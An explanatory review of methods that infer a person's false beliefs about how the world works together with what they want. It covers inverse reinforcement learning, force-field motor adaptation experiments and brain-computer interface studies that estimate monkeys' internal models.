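# Learning What a Person Believes About How the World Works Together With What They Want

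## When sensible behaviour rests on a wrong model of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person or animal wants from what they do. An observer records a series of choices, assumes a rule by which wants lead to choices, and uses it to work back from the choices to the wants. Most versions of the rule assume that the person knows how the world will respond to each action, but people often do not. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic experiment on intuitive physics in which people ignored or underestimated inertia when judging the path of a projectile. A person with that idea of motion who pilots a drone will brake late and overshoot. An observer who assumes that the pilot understands inertia may conclude that they wanted to end up past the target.

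Researchers in neuroscience, robotics, economics and machine learning have therefore built methods that infer a person's mistaken beliefs along with what they want. A small example shows why the two are hard to separate.

### A walk home

Suppose a person walking home each evening reaches a fork, where they can take a short cut over a wet footbridge or go the long way round by road. The usual formalism for such problems is the Markov decision process. In it, the state s is the situation the person is in, here standing at the fork. The action a is what they do, here taking the bridge or the road. The true dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. Under the true dynamics, the person slips and falls on the bridge four times in ten.

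The believed dynamics, B(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities the person acts as if they believed, such as a one-in-twenty chance of falling. The person need not be able to state this figure. It is part of their internal model, which represents how a body, device or environment responds to commands, and an observer can infer it only from the person's choices.

The reward, R(s, a, s′), measures how good an outcome is to the person. The bridge saves 3 units of effort and a fall lowers the reward by C, which the observer is trying to infer. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability of each action in each state. This person takes the bridge on 88% of evenings.

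### From belief and reward to behaviour

Before running a rule backwards the observer needs it forwards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three rules on which most algorithms rely. Under strict optimality the person always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the value that a perfect planner would give it. Maximal causal entropy also uses an exponential, but the values themselves allow for the person's future wavering. Reddy and colleagues build on this last rule, and with the believed dynamics in place it takes three lines:

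Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s. It combines the immediate reward with the discounted value V(s′) of continuing from the next state, averaged over possible next states according to how likely the person believes each one is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. V(s) is a softened maximum over actions. It is close to the best action's value when that action is much better than the others, and somewhat higher when several are about equally good. The third line is the soft-optimal choice rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain.

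Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the same three lines with T in place of B. Economists call this substitution rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about dynamics equal the true dynamics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a "strong identifying assumption". It is appealing because an observer with enough recorded transitions can estimate T directly and treat the person's beliefs as known. The observer then tries candidate rewards, computes the policy that each would produce, and keeps the reward whose policy makes the recorded choices most probable.

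Researchers interpret the randomness in different ways. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but their rewards include passing whims that the observer cannot see. If the whims follow a particular distribution, the choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities given by the formula above. Machine-learning researchers usually add a bonus for randomness to the reward instead and get the same probabilities. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this by the principle of choosing the most random distribution that fits the data, while conditioning each action only on what the person could have known when they took it. Under both interpretations, the formula sets the unit of reward so that one extra unit of value multiplies the odds of an action by about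 2.7.

### Reading the price of a fall

Dividing one choice probability by another and taking logarithms leaves a difference of values. For the walker,

log( π(bridge) / π(road) ) = Q(bridge) − Q(road) = 3 − pC,

where p is the probability of a fall that the person believes in. Both branches end at home, so the value of carrying on cancels. The odds of 88 to 12 have a logarithm of about 2, which gives 3 − pC = 2, and so pC = 1.

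An observer who assumes rational expectations sets p to the true slip rate of 0.4 and infers C = 2.5, which would make a fall a nuisance, slightly less bad than the detour. But if the person believes the slip rate is 0.05, C is 20, and a fall is a calamity that they think will probably never happen to them. The table lists four of the possible pairs of p and C, and what each person would do on learning the true rate.

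| Believed slip rate p | Cost of a fall C | Share of evenings on the bridge | Value of the bridge over the road at the true rate | Share on the bridge once told the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 88% | +2 | 88% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 88% | +1 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 88% | −1 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 88% | −5 | under 1% |

Every pair with pC = 1 fits the record equally well. Ten thousand more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the product, but they would not help separate the belief from the cost. This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could determine a single answer.

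This matters in practice when somebody acts on the inferred reward. A powered wheelchair that plans this person's route home using the true slip rate and C = 2.5 would take the bridge, which comes out ahead by 3 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 2 units. But for a person whose C is 20, the bridge is 5 units worse than the road, and they would reject the plan if they knew the true risk. The same is true of anyone whose believed slip rate is below about 0.13, because their C is then above 7.5 and the bridge's true risk outweighs the saving.

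In this example, the inferred cost is the real cost multiplied by the ratio of the believed slip rate to the true one, here 20 × 0.05 / 0.4 = 2.5. Overconfident people therefore look careless about harm. If someone instead believes the rate is 0.8, the observer infers that they are twice as afraid of falling as they really are.

None of this matters to an observer who only wants to reproduce the walk. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning, imitation and the study of preferences. In imitation, the inferred reward need not match the person's real aims as long as it helps to copy the behaviour. In the study of preferences, that match is the goal. The value C = 2.5 is good enough for copying the walker on this bridge, but not for guiding a choice that the person would make differently with better information.

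The example keeps the belief fixed, which is artificial because somebody who fell on four evenings in ten would soon revise an estimate of 0.05. Reddy and colleagues make the same simplification and think it reasonable for tasks such as operating a robot remotely, where people may have practised with the system and still find it unintuitive.

### How far the error spreads

The walker's belief is wrong by a factor of eight. Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether a smaller error would do much damage.

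Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies only if it specifies the transition function (the dynamics) correctly. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), replaces this yes-or-no criterion with a distance between rewards that is zero only when they rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed rule of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward.

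Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, and one of their tests resembles the footbridge example. A simulated person crosses a grid towards a goal whose reward the observer does not know, past squares of lava that trap anyone who enters. A nearer square gives a reward of 1 to a person who stops there. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a direction other than the one commanded, and the person underestimates that chance. The lower their estimate, the more they pass up the near, safe square and continue to the goal. An observer who assumes they know the true odds can explain this only by inferring a higher reward at the goal. On all three maps that Hong and colleagues tested, small differences between the person's real policy and the assumed one came with small errors in the inferred reward.

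Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the real policy and the assumed one, and that this divergence is at most proportional to the largest error in the believed dynamics. The proof requires that a single reward fit the data best and that the policy respond smoothly to the reward, so that an action which loses appeal as some reward rises does not regain it as the reward rises further. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness condition fails in most real cases and that nobody has established how often the smoothness condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the smoothness condition, and show that without it an adversary could construct tiny distortions of behaviour that make the inferred reward badly wrong.

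The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward under consideration, while Hong and colleagues describe average behaviour when the problem is well behaved. The footbridge is well behaved in this sense because, with C at 20, each percentage point of error in the believed slip rate shifts the inferred cost by half a unit. An error of two points therefore does the observer little harm, but an error of 35 points shifts the inferred cost by 17.5 units. The bound is also loose. One of its factors is 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, so it guarantees little when beliefs are as wrong as the walker's.

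### Mistakes of other kinds

A false belief about dynamics is only one way behaviour can go wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) sorts these ways by the part of the Bellman equation each one changes, which makes the differences between them exact.

A person with false beliefs about dynamics assumes the wrong transition probabilities. One example is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over chance events. The model for this illusion raises every true probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to one. With n a little over 7, the walker's probability of 0.4 becomes 0.05.

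Random error alters the step that picks the best action, and it accounts for the 12% of evenings on which the walker takes the road for no lasting reason. This noise pulls choices towards an even split, but it cannot make someone choose the worse option more often than the better one. A false belief can do that, as it does for the walker with C = 20. Some noise helps the observer, because if a person chose perfectly and crossed the bridge every evening, the observer would learn only that pC is less than 3.

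Poor planning, which alters the discount factor or the number of steps the person looks ahead, can produce exactly the same behaviour as a false belief. Suppose the walker knows the true slip rate and has a C of 20, but the pain of a fall comes the next day and they give tomorrow an eighth of its proper weight. The expected pain, as they weigh it, is 0.4 × 20 / 8 = 1, so they take the bridge on 88% of evenings, just as the walker with the false belief does.

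A false belief about the current state differs from a wrong model of how the world works. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe someone who sets out for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The person understands perfectly well how streets and doors work and is wrong about only one fact. Evans and colleagues represent such a belief as a probability for each possible state, which the person updates by Bayes' rule as they see more. The walker has a false belief of this kind if they think the bridge is dry tonight, and one look at the planks will correct it. If they can see that the bridge is wet but misjudge how well their shoes grip, looking does not help. The distinction depends partly on how the modeller describes the problem, since an unknown slip rate can always be written as a hidden part of the state.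 It still matters to anyone who wants to help, because telling the walker that the bridge is wet corrects only the first mistake, and correcting the second means teaching them how slippery wet wood is.

Mixing up these categories can lead to serious errors about what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases and known rewards, then inferred the rewards under various assumptions. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their reward. An observer who knew the type of bias often needed only a rough estimate of its strength. When the observer had the correct model, most of the biases tested could make behaviour more informative about reward than perfectly rational behaviour was. The study used simulations because nobody can independently observe a real person's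 reward, so its results are about how inference works, not which biases real people have.

### Three ways to break the tie

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) define the full problem as determining a person's reward, the dynamics they believe in, and the real dynamics. Even when the real dynamics are known, the person's choices alone can't determine both the reward and the believed dynamics, so every method needs assumptions or information beyond those choices.

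One strategy is to fix the reward and learn the belief. Reddy and colleagues give people tasks whose goals the experimenter already knows, then look for the dynamics under which their actions make sense. Another is to fit belief and reward together under a prior, which specifies which combinations are plausible before any data arrive. Evans and colleagues do this for beliefs about the state. The third strategy is to collect data that separate belief from reward, for example by telling the walker the true slip rate and counting how often they still cross the bridge.

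## Measuring what the motor system expects, from 1994 onward

Researchers who study movement usually fix the reward by giving people a task whose reward is known, such as moving a hand to a target. Then they change the physics and watch what people do before they can react to the change. An early version of this method used prism glasses, which shift the visual scene sideways. A person wearing them at first misses a target by the size of the shift. With practice the reach becomes accurate, and when the glasses come off, the person misses by the same amount on the other side, an error called an after-effect. Researchers can produce similar errors by altering how a brain-computer interface maps recorded neural activity to cursor movement.

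In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) changed the forces acting on the arm, whereas prisms change where things appear to be.

### A handle that pushes back

Eight people held the handle of a lightweight robot arm and used it to move a cursor to targets 10 cm away. The robot's motors could push on the hand with a force f = Dv, where v is the hand's velocity and D is a fixed matrix. For a hand moving straight ahead at 0.4 metres per second, the push was about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object. The force was zero when the hand was still, so the participants couldn't tell whether the motors were on until they began to reach.

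With the motors off, people moved in nearly straight lines. The researchers then switched the force field on for randomly chosen reaches and hid the cursor during the movement. The hand veered off course, stopped, and made a second movement to the target, which left a hook-shaped path. People then made 1,000 practice reaches, with the field on for about nine in ten. The hooks gradually disappeared, and all eight people's paths became close to their original straight ones. Some had reported intense effort during the first 250 reaches, but by the end many said they no longer felt the field.

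On the remaining reaches the motors stayed off without warning. The hand now bent the opposite way, in roughly a mirror image of the early hooks, and the bend grew with practice. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi explained both kinds of error with one equation for the motor command:

command = force to move the arm + force to cancel the expected field − K(q − q\*) − V(q̇ − q̇\*)

Here q is the arm's joint angles, q̇ is their rate of change, and the starred versions are the planned values. K and V are the springiness and damping of the muscles, which pull the arm back towards the plan. A simulated arm controlled as if there were no field produced hooks like those of the untrained people when the field was on. When the control allowed for the field but the field was off, the simulated arm produced the after-effects.

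The after-effects rule out the simpler explanation that people straighten their reaches by tensing opposing muscles. Tensing raises the arm's stiffness, K, and Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi calculated that roughly tripling it would make reaches in the field almost perfect. But if people stiffened their arms without expecting the field, their reaches would also be straight when the field was off. Their reaches instead bend the other way, so they must be pushing against a force that is no longer there.

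People also learn the timing of the push. In *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010) trained one group in a field that lagged 50 milliseconds behind the hand's velocity. When they removed the field, this group's after-effects came later in the movement than those of people trained without the delay.

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also tested what people expected where they had not practised. After training on the right side of the workspace, people showed after-effects on the left, so they had not merely memorised a force for each position. They expected the same torques at the shoulder and elbow as in training, which means different forces at the hand when the arm is in a different posture. That expectation would be wrong for someone stirring a can of paint, because the resistance at the hand is the same wherever the can stands.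 One typical person moved almost normally on the left in a field that preserved the joint torques, but poorly in one that preserved the hand forces. People's beliefs about the dynamics were therefore accurate where they had practised, but could be wrong elsewhere in a predictable way.

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi used "internal model" to mean a learned rule for producing the force that a planned movement needs. A forward model works in the other direction, predicting the next state from the current state and a command. The after-effect shows that people prepare for the force field, but not that they could predict what some other command would do.

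### Measuring the force directly

A bent path is an indirect measure of expectation because it also depends on the arm's mass and stiffness. *Persistence of Motor Adaptation During Constrained, Multi-Joint, Arm Movements* (Scheidt, Reinkensmeyer and colleagues, 2000) used a more direct measure. After eleven people had adapted to a field, the researchers removed it and programmed the robot to act like a channel with stiff walls. The hand could move only along the line to the target, and sensors in the handle recorded how hard the hand pushed sideways. People kept producing large forces that they no longer needed, and these forces faded much more slowly than they did when people could make errors and learn from them.

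Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, scored such recordings. Their field pushed the hand sideways with 13 newtons for each metre per second of hand speed, so cancelling it at 0.4 metres per second would take 5.2 newtons. The researchers calculated this cancelling force at every moment of a reach and used linear regression to find what fraction of it the person produced. A score of 0 means the person prepared for no field, and 1 means they prepared for all of it. The channel kept sideways movement below 0.6 mm, which left almost no error to correct during the reach, so the force reflected what the person had prepared.

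### An expectation with two timescales

Smith and colleagues used the channel to study savings, the effect in which people who learn a force field and then unlearn it often learn it faster the second time. The simplest model of adaptation represents the expected force as a single number, which moves a little towards the true force after each error. Unlearning returns that number to zero, so the model cannot explain why relearning is faster.

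Smith and colleagues proposed that the expectation x is the sum of a fast part and a slow part, both of which learn from the same error e:

x(n) = x_f(n) + x_s(n)

e(n) = f(n) − x(n)

x_f(n+1) = A_f x_f(n) + B_f e(n)

x_s(n+1) = A_s x_s(n) + B_s e(n)

Here n is the reach number and f is the strength of the field, with 1 for the original field and −1 for its opposite. The retention factors A give the share of each part that survives to the next reach, and the learning rates B give the share of the error that each part absorbs. In the fit to the data, the fast part kept 59% of its value and absorbed 21% of the error. The slow part kept 99.2% and absorbed 2%.

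The table applies these values to 120 reaches in one field and 15 in the opposite field, followed by reaches in a channel. The channel holds the error at zero, so the two parts can only fade.

| Stage | Fast part | Slow part | Total expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 reach in the first field | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| After 10 reaches | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| After 120 reaches | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
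| After 15 reaches in the opposite field | −0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| After 2 reaches in the channel | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| After 10 reaches in the channel | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After 90 reaches in the channel | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Most of the early learning occurs in the fast part, but by the end most of the expectation is in the slow part. Fifteen reaches in the opposite field bring the total expectation to zero without erasing the slow part. In the channel, the fast part soon disappears, so the original expectation returns without any new experience of the original field.

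Smith and colleagues found this rebound in 14 people. Their scores were zero or negative at the start of the channel reaches, rose over the next 10 to 20, and then slowly declined. Neither a single-rate model nor one with separate processes for increasing and decreasing the response predicted this pattern. An observer who tested these people just after the opposite field would have concluded that they expected almost no force, when they held two expectations that cancelled out.

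Smith and colleagues point out that two arrangements can produce identical behaviour. Both parts may learn directly from the error, or the fast part may learn from the error and the slow part from the fast part. Behaviour alone cannot show which arrangement the nervous system uses, but both give the same expected force on each reach.

The model is still in use. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation* (2025), a robot added random forces to people's reaches. This slowed learning, and in the fitted model the loss was mainly in the fast part. In 2026, the brain-stimulation study *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour* fitted the same equations to separate learning from retention. The equations also show anyone inferring a belief from behaviour how quickly that belief can change. A method that assumes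 a person's believed dynamics are fixed would average over very different expectations in the first ten reaches, and an assistant has the same problem with a user who is still learning.

### Several fields, and a change in gravity

The two-rate model has a single running total, so learning a second field always erodes the first. Yet people can learn two opposite fields at once if a cue indicates which to expect. Forano and Franklin (2020), in *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, examined an extended model with one fast part and a separate slow part for each field. This model does not predict a rebound when people learn both fields together, but they found a rebound in two experiments. This suggests that people also have more than one fast part.

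Once someone has learned several fields, their expectation also depends on which one they think is present. Suppose a person has fully learned two equal and opposite fields and gives each a 50% chance of appearing. If they prepare for the average, they push with no sideways force, like someone who has learned nothing. Their models of both fields are accurate, and they lack only a fact about the current situation, as with the closed noodle shop.

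Gravity is a more familiar force, and experimenters can change it in a simulation. Ludolph, Giese and Ilg (2017), in *Interacting Learning Processes during Skill Acquisition*, had people balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. For one group, simulated gravity started at 1.0 metre per second squared and rose by 0.1 after every successful attempt, up to 3.5. As people practised at one level of gravity, they corrected earlier relative to the pole's movement. After each increase, they corrected later again and the pole fell sooner, until further practice restored their timing.

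Ludolph and colleagues conclude that people were continually recalibrating an internal model of the pole. The evidence is weaker than a force-field after-effect because stronger gravity also makes the task harder. The researchers never lowered gravity again, so they could not check whether people who had adapted to a fast-falling pole would correct a slower one too early.

### Where cost enters

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi took the return to a straight path as evidence that people plan the same path whatever the forces. Under that assumption, any remaining bend shows how far the person's expectation is from the truth. Izawa, Rane and colleagues (2008) argued in *Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization* that the best path itself changes with the dynamics.

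They began with two findings that seemed to conflict. After long practice in a force field that pushes sideways, people move along paths that bend slightly against the push, as though they were overcompensating. Yet in channel trials, people produced at most about 80% of the force needed to cancel the field.

Izawa and colleagues calculated what an efficient controller would do. In motor-control work, researchers usually describe what a person wants as a cost to minimise, which is the negative of a reward. During the movement, the cost at each moment was

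w_r (u_x² + u_y²),

where u_x and u_y are the motor commands in two directions and w_r is the price of effort. Once the hand was due at the target, the cost also included penalties for being away from it and for still moving. Nothing in the cost favoured a straight line.

With no field, the optimal path was straight. With a known sideways field, it curved slightly against the push. The controller pushed against the field early, while the hand was slow and the field weak, and then let the field carry the hand back towards the target. This took about 16% less total force than a straight path. At top speed, the controller pushed with less force than it needed to cancel the field. The optimal movement could therefore look like overcompensation in the path and undercompensation in the force.

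Uncertainty also changes the best movement, because a person can safely lean into a push only if they are confident that it will come. Izawa and colleagues trained some people in a constant field and others in one whose strength varied randomly around the same average. The people in the variable field lost the inward curve and reached a higher top speed, as the theory predicted. These differences remained when both groups then made 50 reaches in the same constant field.

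People in the variable field might have learned its average less well, so a second experiment used sideways forces that averaged zero. The theory predicted that people facing more variable forces would speed up early so that they could slow down near the target. The group with the largest variation hit top speed 209 milliseconds into the reach, compared with 243 milliseconds in the constant condition.

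These results raise the same problem as the walker on the footbridge. Suppose that after training, a person's hand follows a path that curves slightly into the push. An observer who thinks the person wants a straight path will conclude that the person overestimates the field. An observer who thinks the person wants to save effort can explain the same path even if the person judges the field accurately or somewhat underestimates it.

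The channel reduces the problem but does not remove it. In their simulations, Izawa and colleagues took the 80% force to mean that people learn only about 80% of the field. But even with a perfect model, their efficient controller pushed with less than the full force at top speed. A low force can therefore come from incomplete learning, planning that saves effort, or both. Comparing the whole force profile with the predictions of a stated cost function is safer than treating its peak as a measure of the belief.

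Reoptimisation has limits too. Orban de Xivry (2013), in *Trial-to-Trial Reoptimization of Motor Behavior Due to Changes in Task Demands*, varied the width of a target and pushed people's hands off line during some reaches. People resisted the push very differently for wide and narrow targets when the width stayed the same for a whole block, but not when it changed at random from one reach to the next. People can thus know that the goal has changed and still use a policy suited to the previous one, whereas most inference methods assume that the policy changes as soon as beliefs or rewards do.

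### Does adaptation need a prediction?

The explanation so far has been that practice changes what a person expects, which in turn changes how they move. In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) argue that the unconscious part of adaptation can change movement without first changing the expectation. They accept that people use forward models to keep track of the body, but doubt that people use them to plan the next movement. In their alternative, direct policy learning, an error directly shifts the command that the person will give next time. In an earlier version, *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020) note that researchers often call such a policy an inverse model, and the internal model of 1994 was of that kind.

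In most experiments the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour, but a mirror can separate them. Take a simple version of direct policy learning:

u(n+1) = u(n) + 0.2 × (target − cursor position)

Suppose the target is straight ahead, at zero, and the hand goes 1 degree to the right. With normal feedback the cursor also goes right, the rule moves the next command left, and after five corrections the error is about 0.3 degrees. With mirror-reversed feedback the cursor goes left, so the rule moves the hand further right, and after five corrections the error is about 2.5 degrees and still growing. A person with a forward model flexible enough to represent the reversal could learn where each command sends the cursor and choose one that sends it to the target.

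In three experiments with 47 people, Hadjiosif and colleagues found that unconscious adaptation to a mirror reversal made errors larger. Direct policy learning would have this effect, but so would a forward model that could shift its predictions and not reverse them. Their stronger evidence is the pattern of adaptation over time and across targets, which fitted direct policy learning but not learning through a forward model.

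The dispute matters for inferring beliefs because a person can use a forward model to pursue a new goal. Someone who knows how a handle responds can work out how to draw a circle with it after practising only straight reaches, while someone who has only adjusted their commands for those reaches may have to learn the circle separately. An observer can say that both people act as if they believe the field is there, but can use that description to predict new behaviour reliably only for the first person.

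Two other papers support the finding about mirrors. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system* (2021) also reports unconscious corrections that work against performance. In *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach* (2026), Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson tested 42 people, half with a 20-degree rotation of the cursor's path and half with a mirror reversal of similar size. Unconscious processes did not contribute to learning the reversal, which extends the finding to small reversals. Both results are consistent with either a rigid policy or a rigid forward model.

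One reply is that mirror-reversal experiments mostly test deliberate strategy. People can learn to reach under mirror reversal, and the 2024 review *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* attributes more than 90% of that learning to conscious strategies, based on where people say they are aiming. A person who deliberately aims left to send the cursor right knows something about how the cursor responds. The objection therefore applies to the unconscious part of adaptation, and the conscious part may still reflect a usable belief.

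Supporters of forward models also point out that people can learn from a visual error on a trial in which they plan a reach but do not make it. This is consistent with people comparing the feedback they predicted with the feedback they observed. However, a person who treated the displayed error as their own could also adjust the planned command directly, so the result does not rule out policy learning.

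One of two further accounts, in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, places the change in where people feel their hand to be. They would then have a false belief about the current state. The evidence for this is so far correlational.

Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, returned to force fields and compared the first disturbed paths with the after-effects. If people adapt by changing the commands they use to reach a given goal, the after-effects should mirror the disturbed paths. The mirror pattern was missing or much weaker than the models predicted. Moullet and colleagues conclude that people behave as though they were aiming at displaced targets. If so, an observer who assumed that they were still aiming at the real target would attribute the whole change to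 their beliefs about the dynamics, when part of it came from a change in where they were aiming.

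## Recovering internal models from brain-computer interface control, 2012–2015

Golub, Chase and colleagues explain in *Brain–computer interfaces for dissecting cognitive processes underlying sensorimotor control* (2016) that experimenters studying reaching can record only some of the thousands of neurons that send commands towards the muscles. Nobody knows the exact rule that turns this activity into movement. People also both see and feel the arm, and the two kinds of feedback arrive with different delays.

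A brain-computer interface avoids these problems. Electrodes record tens to hundreds of neurons, and a computer converts their activity into cursor movement using a BCI mapping the experimenter chose. The experimenter therefore knows the true dynamics exactly and has a complete record of the neurons that directly drive the cursor. Feedback about the cursor comes only through vision. Millions of other neurons still influence the recorded ones, so the brain's part in the task is as complicated as before.

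In the terms of the footbridge example, the state is the cursor's position and velocity, and an action is a pattern of neural activity. The experimenter sets the true dynamics and the goal, so only the believed dynamics are unknown.

### Two monkeys and a cursor

*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) analysed recordings from two rhesus monkeys, A and C. Each had 96 electrodes in the arm area of the primary motor cortex, which picked up an average of 26 units per session in monkey A and 39 in monkey C. A unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrode could not tell apart. The researchers restrained the monkeys' arms. One of 16 targets appeared 7 to 9 cm from the cursor, and the monkey earned water by moving the cursor to the target and holding it there briefly.

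The mapping was

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t) + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the recorded activity, and t counts steps of 33 milliseconds. The matrix A carries the cursor's state forward from one step to the next. Each column of the matrix B corresponds to one unit and gives the direction and strength of the push from one of its spikes. (In the footbridge example, B stood for the believed dynamics, which it does not here.) The offset b roughly cancels the push from the neurons' resting activity. To smooth the movement, the computer averaged the activity over the last five steps.

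The researchers set these values from about 40 calibration trials at the start of each session. The monkeys then reached the target on nearly every trial, in less than a second on average. The errors in the study were therefore the small ones that skilled users make, which researchers had usually attributed to noise in the nervous system.

### Aiming from a position not yet seen

In an earlier paper, *Internal Models Engaged by Brain-computer Interface Control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2012) tested whether a monkey predicts the cursor's movement at all. They hid the cursor until it left a circle around the starting point. The monkey's first aim was slightly off, and its neural activity began to correct the error about 130 milliseconds (four steps) after the cursor appeared.

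If a monkey aimed from where it last saw the cursor, its commands would point at the target from that old position and miss from the current one. The researchers compared the errors from both positions over 9,750 trials and found that they were smaller from the current position. The monkey had not yet seen the cursor there, which suggests that it used a forward model to predict the cursor's position.

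The 2015 study instead measured the delay from the target's appearance to the first neural activity that reflected it, which was 100 milliseconds for monkey A and 133 for monkey C. Both monkeys' commands again suited the cursor's current position better than its earlier positions. *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* (2017) adds indirect support. Updating the cursor from neural activity more often improved control even when visual feedback came no faster, as one would expect if the animals were predicting the cursor's movement between visual updates.

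The 2012 paper also followed a monkey's expectations after a change in the mapping. In 20 experiments, the monkey practised for about 160 trials, after which the researchers assumed its belief matched the mapping. They then rotated the direction in which half the units pushed the cursor by 60 degrees. On the first trial after the change the cursor wandered, although the same activity would have sent it to the target under the old mapping. One command in that trial would have missed by 51 degrees under the new mapping but hit under the old one. The activity fitted the old mapping better for the first 48 trials and the new one better after about 80. This shows that the monkey's expectation outlasted the mapping that produced it, as happens in force-field after-effects.

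### Estimating the belief

The 2012 analysis required a candidate for the monkey's belief, and the old mapping could serve as one only because the experimenters had just replaced it. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, introduced a method that estimates the belief directly. The 2015 study developed this method further under the name internal model estimation.

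The method gives the monkey its own version of the mapping:

x̃(t) = Ã x̃(t−1) + B̃ u(t) + b̃

The tildes mark what the monkey believes: x̃ is its estimate of the cursor's position and velocity, and each column of B̃ is the push it expects one unit to give the cursor. The inferred mapping can match the true one, so the method does not assume that the monkey is wrong.

With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the newest image shows the cursor as it was three steps ago. The monkey starts from that state and adds the effects that it expects from the three commands since:

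x̃(t−3) = x(t−3)

x̃(t−2) = Ã x̃(t−3) + B̃ u(t−2) + b̃

x̃(t−1) = Ã x̃(t−2) + B̃ u(t−1) + b̃

x̃(t) = Ã x̃(t−1) + B̃ u(t) + b̃

At the next step a newer image arrives, and the monkey repeats the calculation from there. The method then assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target from wherever it believes the cursor is:

G = p̃(t) + α(t) ṽ(t) + error

G is the target's position, and p̃ and ṽ are the position and velocity in x̃. At each step, α(t) can take any nonnegative value, so the expected velocity must point roughly at the target but can have any magnitude.

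The monkey's predictions depend on its beliefs, and the researchers can observe neither. They therefore estimated both using expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm for such problems, which alternates between two steps. The first step starts with a guess at Ã, B̃ and b̃ and calculates which predicted paths are probable, balancing the guessed dynamics against the requirement that each path end by pointing at the target. This calculation is exact because the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. The second step adjusts the guess, along with the α values and the noise levels, to fit those paths better. Golub and colleagues typically ran 5,000 rounds. The 2013 version tracked only position and estimated the delay along with the other parameters, while the 2015 version added velocity and fixed the delay in advance.

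An invented interface with three units illustrates the kind of mistake the method looks for. Each spike from unit 1 pushes the cursor right by one, and each spike from unit 2 or 3 pushes it up by one. The monkey is correct about units 1 and 2 but thinks each spike from unit 3 pushes the cursor up by one and left by one.

| Spikes from units 1, 2 and 3 | Actual movement | Movement the monkey expects |
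|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | Straight up | Straight up |
| 2, 0, 2 | Up and right, at 45 degrees | Straight up |
| 0, 0, 2 | Straight up | Up and left, at 45 degrees |

If the target is directly above the cursor, the monkey could use either of the first two patterns. The first works and the second misses by 45 degrees, although the monkey's aim and belief are the same both times. A fixed false belief can therefore cause errors on some attempts but not others.

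### About 65% of the error

Golub and colleagues scored each command by the angle by which the cursor would miss the target if it kept going, and counted any overlap as a hit. At the starting distance in a typical session, an aim about 9 degrees off centre still had an error of zero. They then used the model they had extracted to score the same neural activity by the movement the monkey apparently expected.

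The second set of errors was about 65% smaller (70% for monkey A and 59% for monkey C). On this basis, the researchers attribute roughly 65% of cursor errors to a mismatch between the monkey's internal model and the real mapping. On most trials the cursor went almost straight to the target and both scores were good. On a minority it took a roundabout route, and someone watching the screen might have thought the monkey had stopped trying. Under the extracted model, most of the commands on those trials also pointed at the target.

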